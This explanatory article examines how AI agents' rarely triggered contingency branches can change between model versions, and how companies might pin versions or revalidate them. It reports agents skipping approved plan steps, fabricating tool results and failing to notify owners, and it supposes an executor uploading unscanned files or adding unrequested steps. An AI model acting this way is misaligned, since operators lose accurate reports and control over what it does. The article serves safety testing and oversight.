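# How rarely triggered behaviors change between AI model versions, and how to revalidate them

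## Contingency branches and the models that carry them out

A contingency branch is the part of an approved plan that sets out what to do if a stated event occurs, such as a failed safety check or a service that stops responding. This event is the branch's trigger. Companies now give such plans to AI agents, which are large language models with access to tools (software functions they can call to read a file, query a database or send a message). The executor is the model that carries out the plan, together with its instructions and tools. Model providers release new models every few months, and a new model may carry out the same written branch differently. Because most contingency branches rarely run, people may not notice the change until the trigger occurs.

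*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the plan-then-execute pattern, in which one component (the planner) writes out all the steps and another (the executor) carries them out. A verifier, which may be a human expert, another model or a rule-based program, reviews the plan for approval before the first step runs. It looks for faulty logic, breaches of security rules and steps that don't serve the goal. Because the executor hasn't done anything yet, the verifier can inspect only the written plan.

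The researcher Eric Drexler makes a broader case for separating these jobs in his post on the open agency model. In his design, some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen steps, so people can read a plan and reject it before anything acts on it. He adds that the design describes roles, not the systems that fill them. This can cause problems because a different model can take over the executor's role while the approved plan stays unchanged.

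### A file upload with a rare branch

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of security when agents recover from errors, describes an agent that scans a file for sensitive information, checks that it has authorization to send the file, and uploads it to an outside service. Suppose the approved branch for an unavailable scanner is to retry twice, then hold the file and tell its owner, and never to upload the file unscanned. Suppose also that the workflow runs 1,000 times a day and the scanner fails in 1 run in 10,000.

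The company then needs the branch about once in ten days. If failures are independent, the chance of a week without one is about 50 percent, and the chance of a 30-day month without one is about 5 percent. Real failures tend to cluster, which makes the quiet stretches longer. A half-hour outage would hit about twenty runs in a row, and at the same overall rate the next outage would come about seven months later. If an operator switches to a new model and sees no problems for a week, that is good evidence about how the model handles uploads, but the branch may not have run at all.

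### Where a new version can go wrong

To carry out the branch, the executor has to notice the trigger, choose the right branch, follow its steps, and then stop or return to the main plan. A new version can fail at any of these stages and still handle ordinary uploads perfectly well. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides for customers changing models give a fair idea of how this might happen, though they describe general tendencies, not tests of a branch like this one.

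An executor can detect a broken scanner only if it calls the scanner. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, at its low effort setting (effort controls how much the model reasons), answers from memory instead of calling a search or retrieval tool more often than Claude Fable 5 did. If the same tendency extended to scanning, the new version might find a note that an earlier draft of the file passed, skip the scan and upload the file, even if the scanner had been down all day. A version that does call the scanner could still miss the failure if it gets back an empty report and treats the file as clean.

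The model chooses a branch by weighing its instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models made assumptions, and that it can stop when the user expected it to continue. In an overnight job, it could stop to ask which other scanner to try, in a chat nobody is watching, without alerting the owner. OpenAI offers a prompt to counteract this tendency, which tells the model to favor action and persist until the user's goal is complete. An operator who uses it adds an instruction that competes with "hold the file". The prompt makes an exception for clearly destructive or irreversible actions, but the model must then decide whether sending a file outside the company is one of them.

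Retrying, holding and notifying are separate actions, and a model version may get two of them right but fail at the third. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that when customers switch off the model's reasoning phase, it occasionally writes a tool call into its visible reply as ordinary text. The turn ends normally and the call never runs. If that call was meant to notify the owner, the log contains the message but the owner doesn't learn that the file is stuck. Anthropic also notes that Opus 5, when told to report only severe problems in a code review, may follow the instruction literally and report less. Similarly, an old line in the upload prompt about not bothering owners with minor issues might keep the model from telling them about a held file.

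Versions may also differ in what they do at the end of the branch. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 can add steps that nobody requested. A version with this tendency might hold the file, tell the owner, then cut out the passages that look sensitive and upload the rest. If the scanner comes back ten minutes later, the executor could scan the held file and go on with the upload, or wait for the owner to answer. The written branch doesn't specify which one it should do. Whoever watched the old version make this choice in testing may have mistaken its behavior for part of the plan.

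### Why the same words can lead to different actions

When a programmer writes the branch as code, the computer performs the same steps in the same order until somebody edits the code: on an error, try again, count to two, mark the file as held, send the message. A language model receives the branch as text, along with the user's request, its other instructions and any tool output so far, and computes a probability for each possible next piece of output. The words of the branch shift those probabilities, but how far depends on the model's training, so a differently trained model can take a different action on identical words. Ma and colleagues make the related point that the written procedures operators give to agents are not evidence that an agent performed the steps.

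*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents follow plans written as text. Each of three models wrote a plan for a task, and a general-purpose executor running on the same model received the plan as part of its input. The executor repeatedly acted and looked at the result. A rule-based checker then tested whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The paper reports that 22 to 45 percent of runs passed on three of the four benchmarks, though its detailed results go as low as 12 percent for one model on software repair. In one failed run shown in the paper, the agent skipped two steps and continued with the later ones.

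The models kept to longer plans less often, so comparing plans of similar length is fairer. When plans had four or five steps, Gemma-4-26B kept to its plan least often of the three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, at 13 percent against 26 percent for DeepSeek-V4. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Gemma kept to its plan most often, at 50 percent against DeepSeek's 37 percent. How well a model follows plans may therefore depend on the setting.

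These results have limitations. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The agents were following their own plans, which nobody had approved, and skipping a step is sometimes sensible. The three models also aren't successive versions of one product. Still, the results suggest that a model can't be relied on to follow a plan in its prompt the way a program executes its code.

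### What can change under the executor

The most obvious change is to the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives an example. Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests, such an instruction didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from deliberating at medium effort and above.

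Changes to safety training and safety filters can also change what a model declines to do. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gave the same 25 coding prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. On a prompt with missing data, Claude Haiku 3.5 produced the requested structured output, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty, which the paper attributes to security concerns. A filter can also change which model responds. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that send queries on some sensitive topics to Claude Opus 4.8, even if the operator selected Fable 5. Anthropic said these safeguards took effect in under 5 percent of sessions on average. A report on a security breach, which is the kind of file that needs scanning, might trigger such a filter.

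The serving software, which passes requests to the model and returns its output, can change while the weights stay fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking output from the model's probabilities) among the parts that may change. It describes the occasional differences in behavior as minor, but some have been larger. In 2025, routing errors affected up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's own account, which Chishti and colleagues cite. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* describes differences, some substantial, when researchers reached the same OpenAI models through two of the company's interfaces. The researchers suspected that the problem affected only fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further, but they hadn't checked.

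Operators also rewrite instructions, often on the provider's advice. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic recommends deleting prompt lines that ask for a final verification step, because the model checks its own work without them. This advice doesn't apply to outside checks such as the scan, but someone shortening a long prompt could easily delete the instructions for those too. Software can also add instructions that the operator didn't write. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, adds a line about delegating work when it runs Opus 5 with the standard prompt.

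Tool formats are the last item, and changes to them usually produce an error rather than a difference that is easy to miss. Claude Fable 5 allowed an operator's software to force a call to a particular tool. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects such a request, and Anthropic advises customers to name the tool in the instructions instead, so a step that software used to guarantee now depends on how the model interprets the instructions. An operator who had forced the scan on every run would see the error on the first day, but one who had forced only the message to the owner wouldn't see it until the next time the scanner went down.

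### Versions, snapshots, aliases and drift

A model version is one trained model as the provider serves it to users. A successor is a different version even when it carries the same product name. A snapshot is a version that has a fixed identifier and that the provider says it will not change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias gpt-5.6 sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic said it typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release and recommended full version names for production use.

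You can't tell a snapshot from an alias by its name. On Anthropic's own interface, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. In Claude Code, Anthropic has the short name "fable" stand for Fable 5.1 by default but for Fable 5 in sessions that go through one of its gateways, so two employees of the same company can type the same name and get different models. A snapshot pins the model's weights and configuration, but the serving software can still change.

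Drift is a change in a model's behavior on the same input, either between versions or over time under the same model name. Chishti and colleagues may have seen the second kind when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. A 2023 study of ChatGPT had found similar changes on a larger scale. The difference Chishti and colleagues saw may also have been chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently twice in a row, and some of their prompts passed in one run and failed in another. Establishing drift requires showing that the executor now does something more or less often than before, and a branch that runs three times a month provides very few observations.

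The reviewer who approved the file-upload branch read a few short clauses about a broken scanner. She may also have watched the old version carry them out in a test, and seen it hold the file until the owner answered, before approving the branch. The company then changes the model but not the plan. It could keep the old version in service, test the new one before letting it act, agree beforehand which updates the approval covers, or have ordinary software enforce the branch. The case for each option depends on whether she approved the text of the branch or the behavior of that text and that model together.

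## Keeping the approved model version in service

If the company keeps running the old version, it doesn't have to decide whether the reviewer approved the text of the upload branch or the behavior she saw in testing, because both stay the same. This is the appeal of the first view, which holds that a company should keep using the snapshot it approved and rarely change it, because evidence about a model version stays valid for as long as that version runs.

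Keeping the approved version in service matters more the rarer the branch is. In the upload example, the scanner fails in about 36 runs a year, so a version that stays in service for a year carries out the branch about 36 times, and people can check what happened each time. If the company changes models every three months, each version carries out the branch about nine times, and those runs are weak evidence about the next version. People also learn how a version tends to behave. If it writes confusing messages to file owners, someone can correct the prompt, and the correction should keep working while that version is in service. Chishti and colleagues point out that developers of ordinary software already treat the components they depend on this way, testing a new version before explicitly adopting it.

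This argument works even if the old version is no better than the new one, as long as the provider keeps the old version unchanged.

### What providers promise to keep fixed

Anthropic makes the firmest promise. It "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID" and gives any updated version a new identifier. Some older models still have aliases, but these are disappearing as Anthropic retires the models.

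Up to GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered a dated name (gpt-5.5-2026-04-23) alongside an undated one (gpt-5.5). The only snapshot it lists for GPT-6 Astra is the undated gpt-6-astra, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol* page also lists only an undated name. OpenAI calls these names snapshots, so customers can expect the models to stay fixed, but a revision would not show in the name. OpenAI openly changes the models behind some other names. The alias chat-latest follows the model that ChatGPT users get, and OpenAI updated it in August, October and November 2026 while recommending other models for production. In May 2026, OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing its name.

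Google says that its stable models "usually don't change", which is a weaker promise than Anthropic's. Model names ending in "latest" switch to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. According to a copy of Google's changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026), gemini-flash-latest began pointing to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, the day Google released that model. On Google Cloud, customers had to include the last three digits of gemini-2.0-flash-001 to get the fixed version, because gemini-2.0-flash was an alias that updated automatically.

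The settings that customers can send with each request may change even when the model version stays the same. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of output is, as removed from the October 21, 2026 version of Anthropic's interface. An operator who moves to that version has to delete the setting, even if the reviewer watched the branch run with it. Keeping the approved executor in service therefore means keeping the interface version, prompt and tools as well as the model.

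### Retirement

Providers eventually retire every hosted snapshot. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and keeps close to this minimum. It announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.1 on June 5, 2026, and retired it on August 5, a year after the date in the model's identifier. Customers using Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days, until January 22, 2027. For newer models, Anthropic publishes the earliest date it might retire them. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, that date is September 22, 2027.

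OpenAI promises six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require shorter notice. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. GPT-5 got the full six months, but on October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. That is half the notice a customer would expect, unless OpenAI classes these models as specialized or is relying on the safety and compliance exception. Even so, the GPT-4o snapshot will have lasted about 29 months, more than twice as long as Opus 4.1. Google Cloud announces a retirement date only after releasing a newer stable version, and it closes the old model to new users a month before retiring it.

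These dates can differ between platforms that sell the same model. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set May 1 as the last day for Claude Opus 4, six weeks before Anthropic retired it. On Google's developer forum, the post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* asks why one Google platform lists October 20, 2026, for that model while another lists no date.

Retirement can also break a rare branch without anyone noticing. Suppose the main workflow runs on one model, and the branch calls a second, cheaper model to write the message to the file's owner. If the provider retires the second model, ordinary uploads still work. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its workflow software that steps using two retired Claude models would "fail when they run". This branch would fail the next time the scanner goes down. The company might not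 get a warning email, because OpenAI sends them to customers who are actively using a model and Anthropic to those with active deployments, and three calls a month may not count. A usage report could also miss the model if the branch didn't run that month, so it's safer to search the code and the plan itself for model names.

*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirement to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until then, a company can't run its branch on retired models.

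Changing models rarely also makes each change bigger. Anthropic recommends replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5, with four Opus releases in between (4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5). A company that waited until the retirement notice would have 60 days to deal with everything that changed across five releases.

### Changes around fixed weights

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in its serving systems that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 while the weights stayed the same. The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but a change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. On Google Cloud,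 the bug affected fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out to Amazon's cloud on September 18.

The second bug was a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2. The third bug, a compiler error in the software that picks the most probable next pieces of text, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

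Bugs like these threaten a rare branch less than the 16 percent figure might suggest. If each upload made one request and 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted at random, there would be about a 2 percent chance that any of a month's three scanner failures was affected. A bug that hits requests regardless of their content also affects the thousand ordinary uploads a day, so the operator has a good chance of noticing it. A change that affects only unusual requests is worse. For example, a stricter safety classifier (the software that flags risky content) could block the branch without affecting ordinary uploads.

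Providers can also improve a model under its existing name. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. If a company had tested GPT-6 Sol on scanned documents on September 23, its results would have been out of date two days later.

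*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a much larger change in a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A different model answers tasks using one of 11 strategies, short instructions such as "solve step by step", and GPT-4o judges whether each answer beats one written with a standard strategy. Winning strategies gain a higher score, and the answering model then uses them more often. Liu measured how far the scores learned on text tasks affected the scores later learned on visual tasks, and the reverse. A result of 0 means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong. In May 2026, eight runs averaged 1.18 in one direction and 1.09 in the other. In June, eight runs of the same protocol all gave exactly 0 in both directions.

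Liu concludes that the only plausible explanation is a silent update to the model, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed one and the evidence doesn't rule out other causes. The requests went through a reseller, which could have switched models or returned faulty answers. The protocol also chooses strategies at random and adjusts the scores after every judgment, so even a judge with new preferences should produce results that vary a little from run to run. Exact zeros look more like scores that never changed, perhaps because the judgments weren't getting through. When Liu repeated the test on June 27 through a second reseller, the results were 0.99 and 1.17, close to those from May. An update to the snapshot wouldn't by itself explain why the second reseller was still getting the old behavior.

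A company that buys through a reseller would find it even harder to tell these explanations apart, with so few runs of the branch as evidence.

### When a different model answers

Even if the snapshot doesn't change, a different model may answer. Claude Fable 5's safeguards, for example, pass some sensitive requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Users could see when this happened to questions about cybersecurity or biology, but a third safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models, was hidden. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on these requests. According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5 still answered them itself, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

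Customers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy within days, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on June 11 in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. In statements that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. API customers would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic said it would later add reasons to its server-side fallback, in which its own servers switch the request to another model.

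This is a clear improvement, but when an agent works overnight, nobody is there to read the notice. The operator's software has to detect the refusal and either stop or send the request to another model. If it sends the request on, a model the reviewer never saw carries out the branch.

Anthropic's figure of under 5 percent of sessions is an average, so it is a poor guide to what happens in a rare branch. If the safeguards flagged every run in which the scanner failed and no others, the other model would handle that branch every time, but only 0.01 percent of the company's uploads would be affected.

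Whether branch runs are more likely than ordinary runs to set off a safeguard depends on what triggers the branch. A scanner that times out returns an error message, and the file is no more sensitive than usual. But a failed safety check may give the agent the name of a piece of malware, a list of exposed passwords or a description of an attack. Cybersecurity filters look for such content, and ordinary runs don't contain it. Anthropic's averages don't separate the two cases, so an operator would have to find out by testing. The test would need realistic content, because a filter that blocks the real content might let a harmless dummy file through.

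Safeguards can also stop a branch before it finishes. While GPT-6 Astra does agent work, OpenAI runs checks that can stop a conversation for review. If a check stopped the upload agent after its second retry, the file would stay inside the company but the owner wouldn't hear about it.

Some intermediaries substitute models by policy. NekroAgent's *Model Deprecations & Discontinuations & Redirections* says that its relay service redirects requests for older models to newer ones after the provider discontinues them. This keeps a customer's software running, but the customer no longer gets the version they named. Anthropic's interface returns an error for a retired model, which is less convenient but much easier to notice.

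### Ways to keep a version longer, and what they cost

The most complete remedy is to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on machines the company controls. No provider can then retire the model, change its filters or send requests elsewhere. A company that rents access to a hosted copy can still lose it. Snowflake, for example, withdrew two of OpenAI's open-weight models on the same day it withdrew Claude Opus 4.

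As a rough guide to the cost, Liu budgeted about $50 for 24 hours on one data-center processor in a planned experiment. At that rate, running one processor all year would cost about $18,000, and a large model usually needs more than one. The company would also need staff and spare machines. It would have to handle routing and compiler bugs like Anthropic's itself, and either freeze its serving software or retest the branch after every update. A company whose approval rests on a Claude model can't take this route without starting over, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights.

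A contract is cheaper to set up. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange, through its sales team, dedicated capacity for use after a model's shutdown date. A large customer could also ask for longer notice of retirement and for notice of safety filter changes, which the published schedules don't cover. A small customer probably has little bargaining power. Any such agreement eventually expires, and a provider may insist on an exception for urgent safety changes, like the exception in OpenAI's standard policy.

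Both remedies also mean going without the improvements in newer models, including safety fixes. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, a critic called Terre argues that GPT-4o's training made it especially prone to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and to reinforcing delusions, traits he considers fundamentally unsafe. If the dated GPT-4o snapshots share these traits, a company that keeps one to protect its upload branch has an agent that may give in when an impatient employee insists that the file has to go out now. The evidence about the old version would still be valid, but some of it would show a weakness. A company could use a newer version for most work and send only risky requests to the old one, though it would still need access to the old one.

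The last option is to accept that the version will be retired and compare it with its replacement before then. The company would have to pay for both models during the comparison and make sure that only one of them can upload files. The harder problem is that the branch rarely runs. Over Anthropic's 60 days, the company could expect about six scanner failures, and over six months about 18. With two weeks' notice, it could expect one or two, with about a 25 percent chance of none. To see the new version carry out the branch more often, the company would have to make the scanner fail on purpose.

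## Revalidating before a new version may act

Making the scanner fail on purpose shows how the new version behaves, but the company also needs a rule about what that version may do until the results are in. On the second view, approval lapses when the model changes, and the new version may not act until the company approves it again. Supporters of this view disagree about how much testing to repeat. Under the strict form, the company discards the old evidence and validates the whole agent from scratch. Under the selective form, it tests the behaviors whose failure would do the most damage and blocks the new version if any of them falls short.

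### Starting from scratch

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, set out the strict form of revalidation for banks. A bank keeps an inventory of its models and records whether each one has passed validation. If a provider changes the model underneath an agent, the record goes out of date even though the bank has changed nothing. Under their proposal, an agent can't run unless the inventory shows that its validation is current.

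The rules depend on the agent's risk tier. The company scores the harm a wrong action could do (I, from 1 to 10), the agent's freedom from human oversight (A, from 1 to 5) and the power of its tools (T, up to 20), and combines them:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

A score of 28.5 or more puts the agent in Tier 1, the riskiest tier. A score from 15.2 up to 28.5 puts it in Tier 2, and a lower score puts it in Tier 3.

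Before an agent goes into service, it works through at least 500 test tasks for Tier 1, 200 for Tier 2 or 50 for Tier 3. Software converts the agent's written reasoning from each run into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average of these lists is the agent's baseline, or "Golden Path". In service, a monitor compares the average of the agent's latest 100 runs with the baseline. A human reviews the runs if the gap is moderate, and the agent is taken offline if the gap is large or unresolved.

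When the model version changes, the company suspends the agent immediately. The provider's release doesn't go through the company's own change process, so nothing else would stop the agent from running on an outdated validation. The company then discards the baseline and clears the stored recent runs. A new model may phrase its reasoning differently even when it behaves the same way, so the old baseline could set off false alarms or, worse, leave people thinking the monitor still worked.

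The next step is a new validation, which builds a new baseline and recalculates the alarm threshold. For Tier 1 agents, it includes attempts to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in its input, and tests of extreme values in every tool call. People also have to read at least 10 percent of the reasoning records and judge them acceptable. The agent returns to service only if it passes, and nobody can waive this requirement for Tier 1 or Tier 2. The paper gives no separate reason for the ban on waivers, but a manager is most likely to want a waiver when a retirement date is close and the tests are going badly.

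There is little evidence yet on how well this works. The paper's simulation has 17 agents, uses synthetic numbers instead of a language model's output, and doesn't include a version change. It does show that the inventory can keep a failure from spreading. When one agent failed, the system blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running.

The procedure also doesn't guarantee that anyone tests a rare branch. If the company drew 500 test tasks from its usual uploads, there would be about a 5 percent chance that any of them included a scanner failure. The paper requires the test tasks to cover known edge cases, so the branch gets tested if somebody has listed it. If nobody has, the monitor is unlikely to detect a change in the branch later, because one unusual run among 100 barely changes the average.

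### Testing the riskiest behaviors

Chishti and colleagues propose the selective form of revalidation. The company first writes down how the model must behave, with a measurable threshold for each requirement. It then groups its test prompts by kind of risk and scores each group separately. If any group misses a threshold, a gate holds the update for review. The company can then change the prompt, revise the workflow or use a fallback, and test again.

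Their example is an assistant that writes code. Its database code must pass more than 95 percent of the tests, including some mandatory ones. All its output in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, must be valid, and its code must have no security violations. A version that did better than its predecessor on average but introduced one security violation would fail. For the upload agent, "scanner unavailable" could be its own group, with a threshold of zero unscanned uploads.

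The 25 prompts in their trial covered authentication (such as password hashing), data validation (such as blocking malicious database commands) and structured output (such as JSON and log files). The researchers ran each prompt three to five times on seven Claude models, ranging from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6, for a total of between 525 and 875 responses. They collected the responses by hand through Anthropic's web interface, ran the code where they could, and checked the formatting and whether the responses followed instructions themselves.

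The authentication and database functions stayed stable across versions, but the JSON tasks varied more. Besides the empty outputs described earlier, Sonnet 4.5 returned errors too early, and both it and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing items. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet added explanations when the prompt asked for code only.

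Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also changed exception types, which matters most for a contingency branch. A program raises an exception when something goes wrong, and the code that handles failures often catches only one particular type. Suppose the executor writes the script that calls the scanner, and the company's software holds the file whenever that script raises a timeout exception. If a new version's script raises a general error instead, the software won't catch it and the branch won't start, but every test in which the scanner works would still pass.

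The trial shows that versions differ in ways that could break an application, but it is too small to show how often. The researchers report no pass rates, so you can't tell which versions a gate would have blocked. The web interface doesn't show fixed version identifiers, so the researchers identified versions by the visible model name and the time of each run. Some comparisons are between a small model and a large one, a bigger change than most updates. The researchers also say they set their thresholds by intuition and have no measure of how much relevant behavior their prompts cover.

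*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a frozen set of test cases for products such as clinical research platforms. The company reruns the set whenever it changes the model, the prompt templates or how the software ranks documents, and after major updates to the documents. Testers check whether each answer still meets its requirements, such as refusing to give medical advice, and ignore differences in wording. They then accept the change or go back to the previous version.

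Zhou fills the set with core workflows and failures that people have already seen. A contingency branch could easily be left out, because it isn't a core workflow and, if it has hardly ever run, it may never have failed. Zhou also acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated his framework across organizations. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) has a better rule for this purpose, which is to replay recorded fault scenarios at every model update and accept the new version only if a separate validator approves what it does. This rule still works only for faults that somebody has recorded.

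An older case study shows why each group needs its own score. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) had five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 label online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic. They used four prompts and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8 percent of the combinations of prompt and update. Moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on general comments but lowered it by about 17 points on discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

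Regressions, meaning answers that went from right to wrong, were also unevenly spread. On GitHub, 90 percent of them were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5 percent of the set, so the updates mostly hurt performance on the cases the system was meant to catch. In 64 percent of regressions, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeat runs, so many were not borderline cases.

The comments also show that average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare cases. Only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic, so a model that labeled every comment non-toxic would have been 95.9 percent accurate, higher than any model in the study. Ma, Yang and Kästner conclude that developers should test groups of similar cases, because a single overall score is too coarse and individual answers change too often. The models they tested are now obsolete, and labeling comments is much simpler than carrying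 out a plan, so we can infer little about today's agents from these percentages. But a high average can still hide failures on rare cases, which is why they need separate scores.

### How a low change rate can hide a broken branch

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest a simple measure of drift between two versions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from the system's normal traffic, and g is the type of outcome a version chooses, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorizing an action. If D is 0.03, the versions choose different types of outcome on 3 percent of requests. Abbas and colleagues point out that some of these changes may be improvements, so a person has to look at them. D also doesn't count changes within a type. For example, two versions may both alert the file's owner, but one may write a message the owner can't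 understand.

D has a bigger problem with rare branches. Let q be the share of requests that trigger any contingency branch. Then

D = (1 − q) × D_ordinary + q × D_branch

where D_ordinary and D_branch are the change rates on the two kinds of request. Suppose the upload plan has ten branches, and a different 1 in 10,000 requests triggers each of them, so q is 0.001. One new version changes 2 percent of ordinary outcomes and leaves every branch alone. Its D is about 0.02. Another handles ordinary requests exactly as before but does the wrong thing in all ten branches, every time. Its D is 0.001. By this measure, the version that broke every branch looks twenty times as stable as the one that broke none.

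A test suite can make the second version look even better. If testers drew 500 requests at random from normal traffic, there would be a 61 percent chance that none triggered a branch, in which case the measured D would be zero. If the suite contained only ordinary requests, the measured D would always be zero.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) found a similar pattern in experiments on edited models, where an edit can look narrow on average while completely changing the outcomes for one group of inputs. It also notes that a useful update is supposed to change some decisions, so a low overall D isn't a sensible target.

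Calculating D separately for each branch, using only runs in which the trigger occurred, solves this. The second version would then score 1 on all ten. Testers also need to compare the old version with itself to see how much of D is due to chance. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of agents with faulty tools, two runs of the same task without faults ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Types of outcome should vary less because they are broader than exact end states.

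### Revalidating the file-upload branch

The reviewer approved a short instruction to retry twice, then hold the file and tell its owner, and never upload the file unscanned. Before testing begins, testers need a written account of what this instruction means in each situation they will create, including those it leaves open.

| What the scanner does | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an error or times out every time | Retry twice, hold the file, tell the owner | Upload the file; hold it without telling the owner; ask a question in an unattended chat and stop |
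| Returns an empty or half-finished report | Treat the scan as failed and follow the branch | Treat the file as clean; invent a result |
| Fails once, then works | Use the result of the retry | Upload without waiting for the result |
| Recovers after the executor has held the file | Whichever the reviewer now chooses: scan it again or wait for the owner | Upload a version that the executor has edited itself |
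| Works normally | Scan the file and, if it is clean and authorized, upload it | Hold the file because of a fault that didn't happen |

Invented results are a realistic worry. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), researchers made a tool fail in each of 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 percent of runs and confidently gave a specific wrong answer in 6 to 26 percent. One agent received only half the rows of a table and reported their sum as the total for the whole table. An upload agent that received only half a scan report could likewise declare the file clean.

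The type of fault explained more of the variation in these fabrications than the choice of model did. Agents tended to make things up when a fault left them with information they could use, and to report the problem when they got nothing. Similarly, in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials in which nothing was wrong. Testers who only switch the scanner off would therefore give the new version the easiest form of the test. They also need runs with a working scanner to catch false alarms.

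To stage the trigger, the testers replace the scanner with a stand-in that fails on command, and the outside service with one that records uploads without forwarding them. Everything else should match the real system, including the software that passes tool results to the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several agent frameworks that add their own error handling. One of Google's plugins retries a failed tool up to three times, one more than the branch allows, and OpenAI's agent software turns a tool's exception into a message for the model. If testers bypass this software, the model receives a different failure from the one it would get in deployment.

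The testers then run each version many times under the same conditions. They include the old version to check whether the test is fair. If it also mishandles half-finished reports, either the stand-in is unrealistic or the branch was never as safe as the reviewer thought. In the second case, the new version has to meet the written requirements, because matching the old one isn't enough.

Suppose the scanner returns an error in 30 runs of each version (the right number depends on how rare a failure the company needs to detect). The old version holds the file and tells the owner every time. The new version also holds the file every time but tells the owner in only 21 runs. If the testers count "held and reported" and "held in silence" as different outcomes, D for this branch is 0.3. If they count both as "held", D is zero and they miss the problem.

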